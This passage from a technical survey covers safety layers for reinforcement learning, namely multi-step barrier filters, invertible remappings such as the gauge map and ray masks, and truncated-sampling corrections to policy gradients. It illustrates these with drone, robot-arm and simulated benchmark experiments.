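The constraints stay the same, and setting M = 1 gives the usual filter. With a larger M, the filter favors a small correction now if it avoids a big one later. The policy's future proposals are unknown, so the filter estimates them by running the policy in the model for M steps. The weights were w(j) = 0.85ʲ, so distant corrections count for less.

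The test used a Crazyflie quadrotor whose target path swung 1.5 metres to each side, twice as far as the constraint allowed. A classical linear controller flew the drone, so learning did not affect the results. The table gives averages over five flights of 497 steps. The second column shows results for an alternative remedy that penalises rapid changes in the command.

| Measure | One-step filter | One-step with change penalty | M = 5 | M = 10 |
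|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of the commands | 30.26 | 15.86 | 13.69 | 6.18 |
| Total size of corrections | 2.96 | 2.67 | 2.51 | 2.03 |
| Largest correction | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Number of corrected steps | 76 | 299 | 175 | 194 |

With M = 10, the drone's oscillation near the boundary shrank from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. But the filter intervened earlier and more often, which raised the number of corrected steps from 76 to 194. The smoother filter would therefore look worse if judged only by its intervention rate.

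The change penalty has a different drawback, which is that in simulation it altered fast but safe movements that the one-step and multi-step filters left unchanged. Further simulations with a cart and pole included two reinforcement-learning policies as well as the linear controller. In these simulations, the multi-step filter reduced the rate of change of the commands by up to 73 percent. Solving each problem took about 7 percent longer with M = 2 and 60 percent longer with M = 10.

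Smoother corrections do not help a policy that is heading in the wrong direction. Suppose the drone's target is behind a wide panel and the policy always proposes flying straight at it. The filter removes the part of the motion that would hit the panel, so the drone slides sideways until it is directly opposite the target, where it stops for good. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) takes its title from this kind of resting point. The filter has no model of the task, so the policy has to find the way around the panel.

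### The best policy in a filtered world

A policy trained with the filter in place can learn to account for it. For example, it can learn to avoid chattering or getting stuck if either reduces its reward. Oh and colleagues' theorem, published in conference proceedings in July 2026, gives the best result this kind of training can achieve.

They call a filter perfect if, in every state of the largest control-invariant set, it has two properties:

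1. φ(s, a) is safe for every proposal a.
2. φ(s, a) = a for every safe proposal a.

They then treat the filter as part of the world. The highest return available from each state in this filtered world satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

where s′ is the next state. The best safe policy in the original world satisfies

V(s) = max over safe u of { r(s, u) + γ E[V(s′)] }

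Every proposal leads to a safe action (the first property), so the first maximum cannot exceed the second. The agent can execute any safe action by proposing it (the second property), so the first maximum cannot be lower either. The two equations are therefore the same. This equation has only one bounded solution because γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, so the best achievable returns are equal.

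The best policy in the filtered world is therefore the best safe policy when it runs with the same filter. A policy within ε of the optimum in the filtered world is also within ε of the best safe policy when it runs with that filter.

The theorem assumes that every episode starts inside the largest control-invariant set, and that the system, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. The barrier filter with κ = 1 is not perfect, because at 1.15 metres it rejects braking at 0.5, which is safe. The argument still works with the actions that meet the barrier condition in place of the safe ones. At best, training then finds the optimal policy among those that obey the barrier condition, so gentle correction can lower the best attainable return.

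The multi-step filter fits the theorem less well. It simulates the policy to decide on a correction, so each training update also changes the filter.

The theorem shows that, in the limit of training, an algorithm that provably converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place, provided that it still explores enough. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of convergence to future work. The theorem does not cover algorithms without such a guarantee, such as those whose deterministic policies got stuck when a projection corrected their actions.

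### The Safety Gymnasium tests

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a set of standard tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without touching any of the four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall.

Both filters replaced an unsafe proposal with the action of a learned fallback policy. To decide whether a proposal was safe, the value-based filter used a neural network's estimate, while the rollout-based filter ran the stopping check described earlier, simulating up to 100 steps of the fallback policy.

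Soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm for stochastic policies, trained the policies used with the filters. One baseline was SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode. The other was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which maximises the return while keeping expected violations within a set limit. Each method ran with five random seeds.

Unlike the rollout-based filter, the value-based filter had some violations, because of errors in its network, but fewer than both baselines. CPO had the most violations in Goal, and unfiltered SAC had the most in Circle.

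In Goal, both filtered policies reached nearly the same return. CPO's return was much lower after the same amount of training, but it caught up when it trained for longer. In Circle, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned substantially faster than the others and ended with a higher return. Oh and colleagues suggest that this task rewards speed close to the walls, so an unfiltered agent loses more of its training to crashes.

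These results agree with the theorem but do not test it directly. Neither filter was perfect, and the theorem does not predict that a filter will beat an unfiltered policy that has learned to stay safe. The faster learning in Circle must come from the training process. The experiment also left out projection, so it does not show whether the choice of replacement action matters in practice.

The comparison of training effort leaves out the filter's own training. Oh and colleagues trained the safety policy for 2 million steps, while the main comparison gave each task policy 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle. The violation counts also cover only task training. An engineer could reuse the filter for other tasks with the same car and obstacles, but would need to train it in a simulator, where the car can crash harmlessly.

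### Filters on physical robots

Crashes can do real damage when an agent trains on hardware. *SEVI* (2026) addresses this with a safety layer that rejects risky or unreliable actions during online training and starts a recovery behaviour. The layer is also meant to spare people from watching and resetting robots for hours.

An engineer can also add a filter to a robot after training. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) does this with a barrier filter that limits joint positions, speeds and torques and prevents collisions. The filter can minimize the change in either the torques or the accelerations they cause, so the engineer chooses what "nearest" means. It eliminated violations on a real Kinova arm and reduced them from 10.04 to 0.80 per second on a Unitree H1 humanoid, whose policy had already been trained with safety in mind.

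## Remapping every action into the safe set

Remapping compresses the whole range of proposed actions to fit inside the safe set. Each proposal then maps to a different executed action, but remapping also changes proposals that were already safe. Projection and most safety filters instead leave safe proposals unchanged and move unsafe ones onto the boundary of the safe set, where the policy loses part of its gradient.

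### The gauge map

A neural network can easily keep its outputs inside a box. A hyperbolic tangent (tanh) in the last layer, for example, limits each output to between −1 and 1. The safe set usually has a less convenient shape, such as a polytope with many flat sides. In *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, Tabas and Zhang (2021) convert the box into the safe set with a function they call the gauge map.

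Let v be the network's output, and let Q be a safe set that is convex and bounded and has the origin in its interior. The gauge of v measures how far out v lies relative to the boundary of Q:

γ_Q(v) = the smallest λ ≥ 0 for which v lies in λQ

The gauge is 0 at the origin, 1 on the boundary and greater than 1 outside. If the inequalities Fᵢ·w ≤ gᵢ define Q, the gauge is simply the largest of the ratios Fᵢ·v / gᵢ. For the network's own box, the same measure is ‖v‖∞, the largest component of v in absolute value. The gauge map is

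G(v) = (‖v‖∞ / γ_Q(v)) · v

with G(0) = 0. It keeps the direction of v and changes only its length.

Suppose the safe set is a box with half-widths 0.5 and 1, and the network outputs (0.8, 0.4). The largest component is 0.8, and the gauge is the larger of 0.8/0.5 and 0.4/1, which is 1.6. The layer scales the output by the ratio 0.8/1.6, or one half, and executes (0.4, 0.2). The executed action is 80 percent of the way to the edge of the safe set, just as the output was 80 percent of the way to the edge of its own box.

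The map is invertible because it sends different network outputs to different actions and reaches every safe action. It preserves directions, so two outputs with the same image must lie on the same ray from the origin. Along a ray, the ratio ‖v‖∞ / γ_Q(v) is constant, since doubling v doubles both the norm and the gauge. The map therefore scales each ray by a constant factor, which keeps different outputs on it distinct. To reach a given safe action w, the network outputs the point v on the same ray with ‖v‖∞ = γ_Q(w). That point is inside the box because the gauge of a safe action is at most 1.

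Tabas and Zhang used DDPG to train a policy through this map to regulate the frequency of a simulated power grid with three generators. The generators' angles had to stay within 0.1 radians of their set point. The policy never broke this limit in training and ran the grid at a lower cost than a safe linear controller did. A second policy, trained with a penalty for violations, broke the limit early in training, learned to stay within it, then broke it again in a test.

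### Choosing a centre

The formula requires the origin to be inside the safe set, but it often isn't. At 1.15 metres from the wall, the drone's safe actions run from 0.48 to 2, so an action of 0, which means doing nothing, is unsafe. The layer therefore subtracts an interior point c from the safe set, applies the gauge map to the shifted set, and adds c back.

If the centre is the midpoint, 1.24, the safe range extends 0.76 to each side. Dividing a proposal by 2 puts it between −1 and 1, so the proposal −1 becomes −0.5 and the layer executes 1.24 − 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.86. This is the linear remapping from the first example. If the centre c is 1 instead, the layer turns −1 into 0.74 and 1 into 1.5, and the map's slope changes abruptly at the centre because the two sides of the range have unequal lengths.

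Tabas and Zhang use the action of their safe linear controller as the centre, and prove that it lies in the interior of the safe set as long as the system is not on the boundary of the control-invariant set. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions*, apply the gauge map to the actions that satisfy a barrier condition. Such a controller may not be available in that setting, so they use the Chebyshev centre, which is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set, and find it by solving a linear program at every step. To avoid solving a linear program during operation, Tabas and Zhang (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Model Predictive Control Using Neural Networks*, look in advance for a simple function of the state that always gives an interior point. A single affine function was enough in their test system.

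The safe set has no centre if it has no interior. When the drone is 1 metre from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, full braking is its only safe action, so a remapping layer needs a special case for that state.

### Radial squashing and alpha-projection

Two other rules also move actions along rays from a centre. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* introduces radial squashing and compares it with the older alpha-projection. Let b be the point where the ray from c through the proposal a leaves the safe set. Radial squashing executes

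u = c + tanh(‖a − c‖ / ‖b − c‖) · (b − c)

Alpha-projection leaves a safe proposal unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with b. It resembles ordinary projection but moves the proposal toward the centre instead of toward the nearest safe point.

The table applies the rules to the box with half-widths 0.5 and 1, centred on the origin.

| Rule | Unsafe proposal (0.8, 0.4) | Safe proposal (0.4, 0.2) | Invertible |
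|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | (0.50, 0.40) | (0.40, 0.20) | No |
| Alpha-projection | (0.50, 0.25) | (0.40, 0.20) | No |
| Radial squashing | (0.46, 0.23) | (0.33, 0.17) | Yes |
| Gauge map | (0.40, 0.20) | (0.20, 0.10) | Yes |

Alpha-projection maps every unsafe proposal on a ray to the same boundary point, so it is not invertible. It still causes less aliasing than projection does at a corner. Radial squashing is invertible, but it reaches only the interior of the safe set because tanh never reaches 1. It hardly moves proposals near the centre.

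### What happens to the gradient

For a deterministic policy, the Jacobian D of the remapping takes the place of the projection's matrix M:

∇θ J = E[ ∇θ μ(s) · Dᵀ · ∇u Q(s, u) ]

With an invertible map such as the gauge map, D has full rank wherever it exists, so it never removes a direction from the gradient. In the earlier corner example, where both components had to be at most 1, projection left no gradient at the proposal (2, 1.5). Suppose again that each component can range from −3 to 3. The safe set is then a box centred on (−1, −1), and the gauge map multiplies the proposal by 2/3 and adds the centre. The layer therefore executes (0.33, 0), where the slope of the return is (−0.27, 0.6), and two thirds of that slope reaches the policy. Training moves the proposal to (1.8, 1.95), which the layer maps to the best action, (0.2, 0.3).

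Alpha-projection allows only partial improvement. It executes (1, 0.67), and the policy can still learn to lower the second component to 0.3. But the executed action cannot leave the boundary, so it settles at (1, 0.3), with a return of −0.64.

An invertible remapping also creates no new local peaks in the return, because the map and its inverse are both continuous. However, the gradient can become very small. At 1.15 metres from the wall, changing the drone's proposal by 1 changes its braking by 0.38. At 1.01 metres and the same speed, the safe range has narrowed to between 1.90 and 2, so the same change alters the braking by only 0.026. The small gradient is accurate, since the choice matters little when all safe actions are nearly the same. But the network shares its weights across states, so states with a wide safe set dominate its training.

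The gradient of radial squashing never vanishes in any direction, as the benchmark paper points out, but it can become so small that single-precision arithmetic rounds it to zero. For the proposal −1 at 1.15 metres, the slope is 0.011, compared with 0.38 for the gauge map. At 1.01 metres, the proposal is 56 times as far from the centre as the boundary is, and the computed slope is zero. The gauge map has a milder version of this problem if a tanh keeps the network's outputs in their box. To execute an action near the boundary, the network has to output nearly 1 or −1, and at an output of 0.99 the slope of the tanh is only 0.02.

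The gauge map also has kinks. Tabas and Zhang describe their policy as differentiable, but their proof establishes only the existence of subgradients, which stand in for the derivative at a kink. Kinks occur where a ray starts to leave the safe set, or the network's box, through a different face. In the box with half-widths 0.5 and 1, take the output (0.4, 0.4). Lowering its second component slightly moves the second executed component half as far, while raising it slightly moves the executed component the same distance. Automatic differentiation handles these kinks as it does those of rectified linear units, but the gradient can jump between neighbouring outputs.

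Remapping also turns the same output into different actions in different states. At 1.5 metres from the wall and 2 metres per second, every action is safe, and a proposal of 1 brakes at 1. At 1.15 metres, the same proposal brakes at 1.62, and the policy has to propose −0.63 to brake at 1. The policy must therefore learn how the safe set changes as well as how to fly. Yang and colleagues recommend the Chebyshev centre partly because it makes the function the network has to learn smoother.

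Their experiments show that a full-rank gradient does not guarantee a better policy. They trained networks through a gauge map and through a differentiable projection, using a known model of the system instead of reinforcement learning. In a cruise-control task, the average cost over five starting states was 270.9 for the gauge map and 258.3 for projection. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the costs were 2,157.8 and 1,900.7. But the gauge map took about a quarter less time to train in both tasks. Both methods did better than a policy that received its filter only after training, which had costs of 818.2 in cruise control and 2,557.6 in collision avoidance.

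### When the log-determinant matters

If the policy is stochastic, remapping changes the probability density of its actions. Where the map squeezes proposals together, the density rises:

log p(u | s) = log π(a | s) − log |det D|

The determinant of D is the factor by which the map changes a small volume around the proposal.

This correction doesn't depend on the policy's weights once the agent has sampled a proposal, so the standard policy gradient doesn't need it. The reasoning is the same as in Gros and colleagues' proof for projection, and Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) prove the result for a remapping they call the ray mask in *Excluding the Irrelevant*. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy algorithm, limits each update using the ratio of an action's probabilities under the new and old policies. Both probabilities contain the same determinant, so it cancels. A deterministic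 policy has no density, so it needs no correction.

SAC is different because it adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the actions are. If the bonus is for the entropy of the executed actions, it must include the log-determinant. SAC also differentiates through the sampling, so the proposal depends on the weights, and therefore D usually does too.

In the braking example, D is the same for every proposal in a given state, so the term changes the value of the state but not which action SAC prefers there. The logarithm of D is −0.97 at 1.15 metres and about −3.6 at 1.01 metres, so the bonus shrinks as the drone nears the wall. This gives the agent a small extra incentive to stay away from the wall. An engineer who doesn't want this effect can treat the remapping as part of the environment and reward the entropy of the proposals, which requires no determinant.

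The entropy is harder to define for the rules that are not invertible. Alpha-projection, like projection, concentrates probability on the boundary. The robotics benchmark therefore uses one density for the interior and another for the boundary, with an arbitrary relative weight between them. The paper on the differentiable projection layer suggests that combining the layer with SAC may be infeasible because the aliasing is more severe.

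### Ray and generator masks

Stolz and colleagues use remapping to speed up learning as well as to keep it safe. Their ray mask executes

u = c + (λ_safe / λ_all) · (a − c)

Here λ_safe and λ_all are the distances from the centre c of the safe set to the boundaries of the safe set and the full action range, measured in the direction of the proposal. Because the ray mask measures both distances from c, it leaves the proposal c unchanged, unlike the gauge map. At 1.15 metres from the wall, the ray mask turns −1 into 0.71 and 1 into 1.18. It leaves proposals above c = 1.24 unchanged, because the safe range and the full range both end at 2.

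The generator mask requires the safe set to be a zonotope, which is the set of all points

u = c + Gβ, with every component of β between −1 and 1

The policy outputs β, which weights the columns of the matrix G, called generators. If there are more generators than action components, the mask isn't invertible. For the flat drone, Stolz and colleagues start from the generators (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0), which they rescale in each state. Before rescaling, β = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and β = (0, 0, 1) both give the action c + (1, 0). This aliasing is less harmful than projection's because the generators span every direction, so a small change in β can still move the executed action in whichever direction the critic's slope points.

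A third method, the distributional mask, cuts off the policy's probability density outside the safe set.

Stolz and colleagues tested the masks with PPO on four tasks, with ten random seeds each. In Seeker, a point must reach a goal behind an obstacle. Two tasks require stabilising a quadrotor, one in two dimensions and the other in three. In Walker2D, a two-legged robot must walk without exceeding a limit on the total power of its joints. One comparison method replaces each unsafe proposed action with a random safe one, and the baseline is PPO without correction. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the return after training.

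| Method | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | −71.0 ± 19.7 | −0.80 ± 0.15 | −1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.2 ± 0.1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 ± 20.0 | −0.25 ± 0.03 | −0.68 ± 0.09 | 235 ± 130 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 ± 16.4 | −0.26 ± 0.05 | −0.63 ± 0.03 | 1,942 ± 993 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 ± 22.0 | −0.25 ± 0.02 | −0.68 ± 0.07 | 1,444 ± 703 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 ± 20.0 | −0.23 ± 0.02 | −0.66 ± 0.02 | Too slow to run |

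All the corrections beat PPO alone. But in the quadrotor tasks, the masks did about as well as random replacement, so most of the benefit there came from removing unsafe actions, whatever the method. The masks were clearly better in Seeker and Walker2D. Part of the gap in Seeker comes from the evaluation, which turned off the policy's randomness. With random replacement, the agent often reached the goal during training but failed in all ten evaluation runs that Stolz and colleagues plotted.

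Based on the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking beats replacement when the safe set is not too small. The safe set made up 70 percent of the action range in Seeker but only 28 and 25 percent in the quadrotor tasks. Walker2D doesn't fit this pattern. Its permitted set fills only about 8 percent of the range, yet the ray mask earned about eight times as much reward as replacement.

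The Walker2D baseline is also unusually weak because the episode ended whenever an action broke the power limit. When Stolz and colleagues removed the limit, PPO earned 2,178, only slightly more than the ray mask, and 0.05 percent of its actions would have met the limit. The generator mask did worse than the ray mask, probably because its policy had to output 36 numbers to control six joints. It did better than the ray mask in early trials with 12 generators.

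Most of the extra computing time went into finding the safe set. In Seeker, training took 0.05 hours without correction, 0.70 with the generator mask and 0.87 with the ray mask. Random replacement, which needs the same set, took 0.82 hours. In Walker2D, where the set is fixed, training took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask as with PPO alone, and 2.7 times as long with the ray mask.

### Feasible action mapping

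Remapping along rays can spread actions very unevenly over the safe set. In the box with half-widths 0.5 and 1, the gauge map sends half of all network outputs into a quarter of the safe set. If the safe set were 60 times as long as it is wide, half of the outputs would land in less than 1 percent of it. An agent that explores at random would then rarely try most of its safe actions.

Richter, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) address this with a more general map in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping*. They require the map to be invertible mainly to avoid action aliasing. Invertibility also lets an engineer convert an expert's executed actions into the proposals that would have produced them and add those proposals to the training data.

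The algorithm maps a proposal a from a fixed convex set with interior point a_c to an action u in the safe set with interior point u_c:

1. Compute the direction d = a − a_c and the factor α by which d must grow to reach the boundary of the proposal set.
2. Transform the direction into d′ = φ(d).
3. Find the factor β for which u_c + βd′ lies on the boundary of the safe set.
4. Execute u = u_c + (β/α)d′.

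If the proposal equals a_c, the algorithm returns u_c. Otherwise, the executed action is the same fraction of the way to the boundary as the proposal was. In this subsection, φ is the change of direction, which must be continuous and invertible and must map rays to rays. Running the same algorithm with the two sets exchanged and φ replaced by its inverse undoes the map.

If φ leaves directions unchanged, the algorithm distributes actions as unevenly as the gauge map. Richter and colleagues offer two alternatives. For actions with two components, area matching rotates each ray so that the share of the area swept up to its angle is the same in both sets. If the proposals are spread evenly over their set, each angular slice of the safe set then receives actions in proportion to its area, although the spread along the rays can still be uneven. For any number of components, a linear version approximates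 both sets by ellipsoids and stretches directions to turn one ellipsoid into the other. In the box example, this halves the first component, which turns (0.8, 0.4) into (0.4, 0.4) and spreads the actions evenly.

The method was applied to a robot arm that plays table tennis. The policy chooses a target position and speed for each of eight joints, 31.25 times per second, and a planner then computes how each joint reaches its target in the next 32 milliseconds. A target is allowed if some plan reaches it within the limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk, and ends in a control-invariant set. A small optimisation problem finds how far the allowed targets extend along a ray, so the method doesn't require a list of the safe set's faces. The engineer computes the linear transformation only once, before operation. The mapping guarantees a plan only for the current step, so the control-invariant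 set is needed to ensure that there will be another plan at the next one.

The mapping took 23 microseconds on average for one joint, and 83 microseconds at most. Computation for all eight joints, including the planner, took at most 0.47 milliseconds on four processor cores.

Richter and colleagues compared the mapping with four other controllers in simulation, training five agents for each. Three let the policy choose only a position, a speed or an acceleration for each joint, scaled to the range the joint could reach. The fourth let it choose any position and speed, and the planner got as close as it could. With SAC, the agents that used the mapping learned fastest and were significantly better at returning the ball, hitting it fast and giving it topspin. Backspin and aim did not differ significantly.

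With a stronger learning algorithm and larger networks, the mapping was still significantly better in eight pairwise comparisons. When the policy could make only about eight decisions per second, it was better in 13. No other controller was significantly better than the mapping on any measure.

These results support giving the policy a range of actions that it can carry out. They are weaker evidence for invertibility, since none of the other controllers used projection or a ray mask, and the fourth also changed the planner's objective. The method has also worked on a physical robot, which beat professional-level players in official matches.

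### What remapping requires

Remapping requires much more information than checking whether one proposal is safe, because the layer has to find an interior point to use as the centre and the distance from it to the boundary along a ray. It has to do this at every step, even when the proposal is already safe. The distance takes only a few divisions if the safe set is given as a list of inequalities, but the ray mask needs a linear program if the set is a zonotope. The set must also have no gaps along any ray from the centre, which convexity ensures. So if the drone can pass a pillar on the left or the right, an engineer has to choose one side or use a different rule.

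Moving safe proposals does not lower the best return the agent can reach. Oh and colleagues' argument still holds, because an invertible map onto the whole safe set lets the agent take any safe action by proposing a different one.

Remapping would distort nearly all the actions of a policy trained without a safety layer, whereas a projection would leave its safe actions unchanged. A policy trained with remapping needs the same map in operation, because the map determines which action each output produces. The intervention rate is also of little use for evaluating such a policy, since the layer changes almost every proposed action.

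### Learned maps

When the safe set has no convenient description, a neural network can learn the map from examples. *FlowPG* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2024) uses a normalizing flow, a chain of simple invertible functions with learned parameters. It first collects safe actions by simulating a particle that moves freely within the safe set and bounces off its walls. It then trains the flow to turn evenly distributed points in a box into actions like those collected, with the state as an additional input. Finally, it uses DDPG to train a policy that outputs points in the box, which the flow turns into actions.

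Evenly distributed points replaced the more usual Gaussian distribution, which was tried first. With the Gaussian, the flow mapped points far from the centre to unsafe actions, and the policy was free to output such points.

Because a flow is invertible, Brahmanage and colleagues can easily check which safe actions the policy can reach. They run known safe actions backward through the flow and measure the share that lands in the box. If this share is low, the best action may be out of reach. Compared with the Frank-Wolfe method of Lin and colleagues, FlowPG had up to ten times fewer constraint violations and trained several times faster. But FlowPG satisfies the constraints only with high probability, so an engineer who needs a guarantee still has to apply an exact correction to its output.

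*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies* (2024) points out that FlowPG needs a large collection of allowed actions for each state. The paper's method avoids this by using invertible functions built by hand from the constraints and knowledge of the task.

The method in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) requires only a model that can check whether an action is feasible. They train a first network to turn random inputs into feasible actions, spread as evenly as possible. They add noise to its outputs and check the results to find feasible actions it has missed. A second network then learns the task by choosing inputs for the first. Because the training data contain these inputs instead of the executed actions, PPO and SAC don't need the Jacobian determinant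 of the learned map.

This map should reach every feasible action, but it need not be invertible, so aliasing can occur again. Theile and colleagues use the feasibility model to speed up learning, even when it is only approximate, and do not aim for a safety guarantee. In a robot-arm task with obstacles and a path-planning task, their method outperformed projection and methods that penalise violations. The advantage was largest in path planning, where the feasibility model was approximate.

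Learned maps can handle safe sets that are not convex, but they have trouble when the set is in separate pieces. A continuous function that maps a connected box into both pieces must also map some inputs into the gap between them. If the drone can pass a pillar on either side, some inputs will steer it into the pillar. Training can make these inputs rare but cannot eliminate them.

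## Drawing a new action when the first is unsafe

A safety layer can also keep safe proposals and draw a new action only when a proposal is unsafe. Unlike remapping, this works even if the safe set consists of separate pieces. The new action can come from the policy, a uniform distribution over the safe set, or a fallback controller. These options produce different distributions of executed actions, and only redrawing from the policy changes the formula for the gradient.

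### Three procedures

Let π(u) be the policy's probability density in the current state and U the safe action set. The probability that a single draw is safe is

Z = ∫ π(u) du, taken over U

With repeated draws, also called rejection sampling, the layer draws from the policy until it gets a safe action. With uniform replacement, it draws once and, if the action is unsafe, picks a safe action from U uniformly at random. With fallback replacement, it replaces an unsafe action with the fallback controller's action, f.

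Suppose the drone is again 1.15 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second, so its safe actions run from 0.48 to 2. Its policy is a Gaussian with mean 0 (coasting) and standard deviation 0.5, so Z is about 0.17. The fallback controller brakes at 2.

| Procedure | Density at a safe action u | Average braking |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated draws | π(u) / Z | 0.75 |
| Uniform replacement | π(u) + (1 − Z) / volume of U | 1.16 |
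| Fallback replacement | π(u), plus probability 1 − Z of executing f | 1.79 |

With projection, the drone would brake at 0.52 on average. Repeated draws preserve the policy's preferences among safe actions. If the policy chooses one safe action twice as often as another, so does the drone. Uniform replacement adds the same probability to every safe action, which Krasowski and colleagues expect to encourage exploration but make less use of what the policy has learned. Fallback replacement puts all the added probability on one action.

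With uniform and fallback replacement, the new action doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so the learner can use the same stochastic gradient as with projection. However, all unsafe proposals in a state have the same expected result, so action aliasing is complete. A deterministic policy gets no gradient through either rule, whereas projection preserves the part of the gradient along the boundary.

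*RECREG* (2026) trains a backup policy alongside the task policy, and the safety layer approves more actions as the backup improves. If the layer wrongly approves unsafe actions early in training, the task policy may get stuck proposing unsafe actions that earn high rewards, unless the training includes a corrective mechanism.

### The truncated density

With repeated draws, the layer executes u if some number of unsafe draws, each with probability 1 − Z, comes before it. Adding up the possibilities gives

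p(u) = π(u) · [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = π(u) / Z

for safe u, and zero elsewhere. This is the policy's density, truncated to the safe set and rescaled so that it integrates to one. Any safe set with a positive Z will do, whether or not it is convex.

An engineer who turns off the policy's randomness after training needs a single action, and the natural choice is the most probable safe one. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, note that for a Gaussian this is the safe action nearest to the mean, measuring distance in each direction in standard deviations. Turning off the randomness therefore replaces the repeated draws used in training with a form of projection. In the example, the drone's braking drops from an average of 0.75 to 0.48.

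### The gradient of log Z

The policy gradient requires the log-probability of the executed action, which is now log π(u) − log Z. Since Z depends on the policy's weights, the gradient becomes

∇θ J = E[ (∇θ log π(u) − ∇θ log Z) · A(s, u) ]

The average is over executed actions, and A is the advantage of the truncated policy. The extra term has a simple meaning:

∇θ log Z = (1/Z) ∫ ∇θ π(u) du = E[ ∇θ log π(u) ], with u drawn from p

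The subtracted term is the average of ∇θ log π over the safe draws, so subtracting it means comparing each executed action with the other actions the layer might have executed.

For a Gaussian, the derivative of log π(u) with respect to the mean μ is (u − μ)/σ². Suppose the drone brakes at 0.6 and does better than average. Without the correction, the derivative is (0.6 − 0)/0.25 = 2.4, so the update raises the mean. But 0.6 is gentler than the average executed braking of 0.75, so the policy should shift toward gentler braking. The corrected derivative is (0.6 − 0.75)/0.25 = −0.6, so the update lowers the mean.

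Leaving out the correction doesn't bias the gradient if the critic is exact. The missing term is the same for every action in a state, so it multiplies the average advantage, which is zero with an exact critic. If the advantage estimates in that state are off by an average of b, the uncorrected gradient contains an error of b · ∇θ log Z. This error pushes the policy into the safe set when b is positive and out of it when b is negative.

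PPO has a further problem. Unlike the determinant of a remapping, Z does not cancel in the probability ratio that limits its updates:

p_new(u) / p_old(u) = [π_new(u) / π_old(u)] · [Z_old / Z_new]

If the drone's mean moves from 0 to −0.1, the uncorrected ratio for braking at 0.6 is 0.77, which is outside PPO's usual limit of 20 percent. The true ratio is 1.06.

For SAC, the omission can create an incentive to leave the safe set. If the algorithm computes its entropy bonus from −log π(u) instead of −log p(u), the bonus is too large by −log Z. This excess is 0.2 when the policy's mean is 1, 1.8 when it is 0, and 6.5 when it is −1, so the agent gets a larger bonus by making safe actions unlikely.

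### Experiments with and without the correction

The same omission occurs with discrete actions. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained PPO to harvest resources in a simple strategy game. Both versions drew only from permitted units, but the uncorrected one computed its updates as if no restriction had applied. On the smallest map, the uncorrected version needed 12 percent of the training budget to solve the task, and the corrected version needed 9 percent. On the largest, they needed 49 and 18 percent. These are averages over only four random seeds, but *Gym-µRTS* (2021) also found that the corrected version did better in the full game.

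In *Generative Modelling of Stochastic Actions with Arbitrary Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Chen, Karunasena and colleagues studied the problem in a simulated city, where an agent places emergency resources in districts. A resource can move only to a neighbouring district, and resources that work together must stay close to each other. It is easy to check whether a placement is permitted, but describing the full set of permitted placements can take exponentially many inequalities.

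Their policy is a normalizing flow that outputs one placement at a time with an estimate of its log-probability. The layer draws a batch of placements, discards the invalid ones, and executes one of the others at random. The same batch supplies the correction. If l of the S draws are valid, l/S estimates Z, and the average of ∇θ log π over the valid draws estimates ∇θ log Z. The formula in their algorithm is larger by a factor of S/l, which appears to be a mistake.

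When Chen and colleagues used the standard gradient instead, the number of valid draws per batch fell rapidly, and the program could crash because none were left. The same happened when they kept the correction but estimated the log-probability more crudely. With their full method, 64 checks per step were enough in a task with 1,000 possible placements, whereas masking had to check all 1,000. Their method needed more training steps than masking but converged about ten times faster in computing time.

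For continuous actions, Stolz and colleagues' distributional mask of 2024 already used the truncated density but treated Z as a constant. The 2025 work puts the correction back. If the safe set is a box and the policy is a Gaussian with independent components, Z has a closed form, which is the product over the components of

F(upper limit) − F(lower limit)

where F is the component's cumulative distribution function. For other convex sets, Stolz and colleagues compute Z for the largest box inside the set, the smallest box around it, or a weighted average of the two.

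The experiments used PPO and SAC, with ten runs each, on two navigation tasks and a quadrotor task. In navigation, the policies that ignored Z learned poorly or not at all, while those with a correction reached much higher returns. On the quadrotor, SAC without the correction did not learn at all when the safe set was a box. Ignoring Z did slightly better than approximating it only for PPO on the quadrotor with a polytope as the safe set.

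The weighted average gave the most accurate estimates of Z on randomly generated polytopes, but training with the outer box often gave the highest returns. Stolz and colleagues suspect that very small values of Z make training numerically unstable, so a slight overestimate helps.

SAC also has to differentiate the executed action with respect to the policy's weights. Stolz and colleagues write an accepted draw as u = μ + σε and hold the random number ε fixed, which does not account for the set of accepted ε shifting with μ. In the braking example, this gives a derivative of 1, although the average executed action moves only 0.2 times as far as μ. If the safe set is a box, the layer can get the correct derivative by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and converting it with the inverse of the truncated distribution function.

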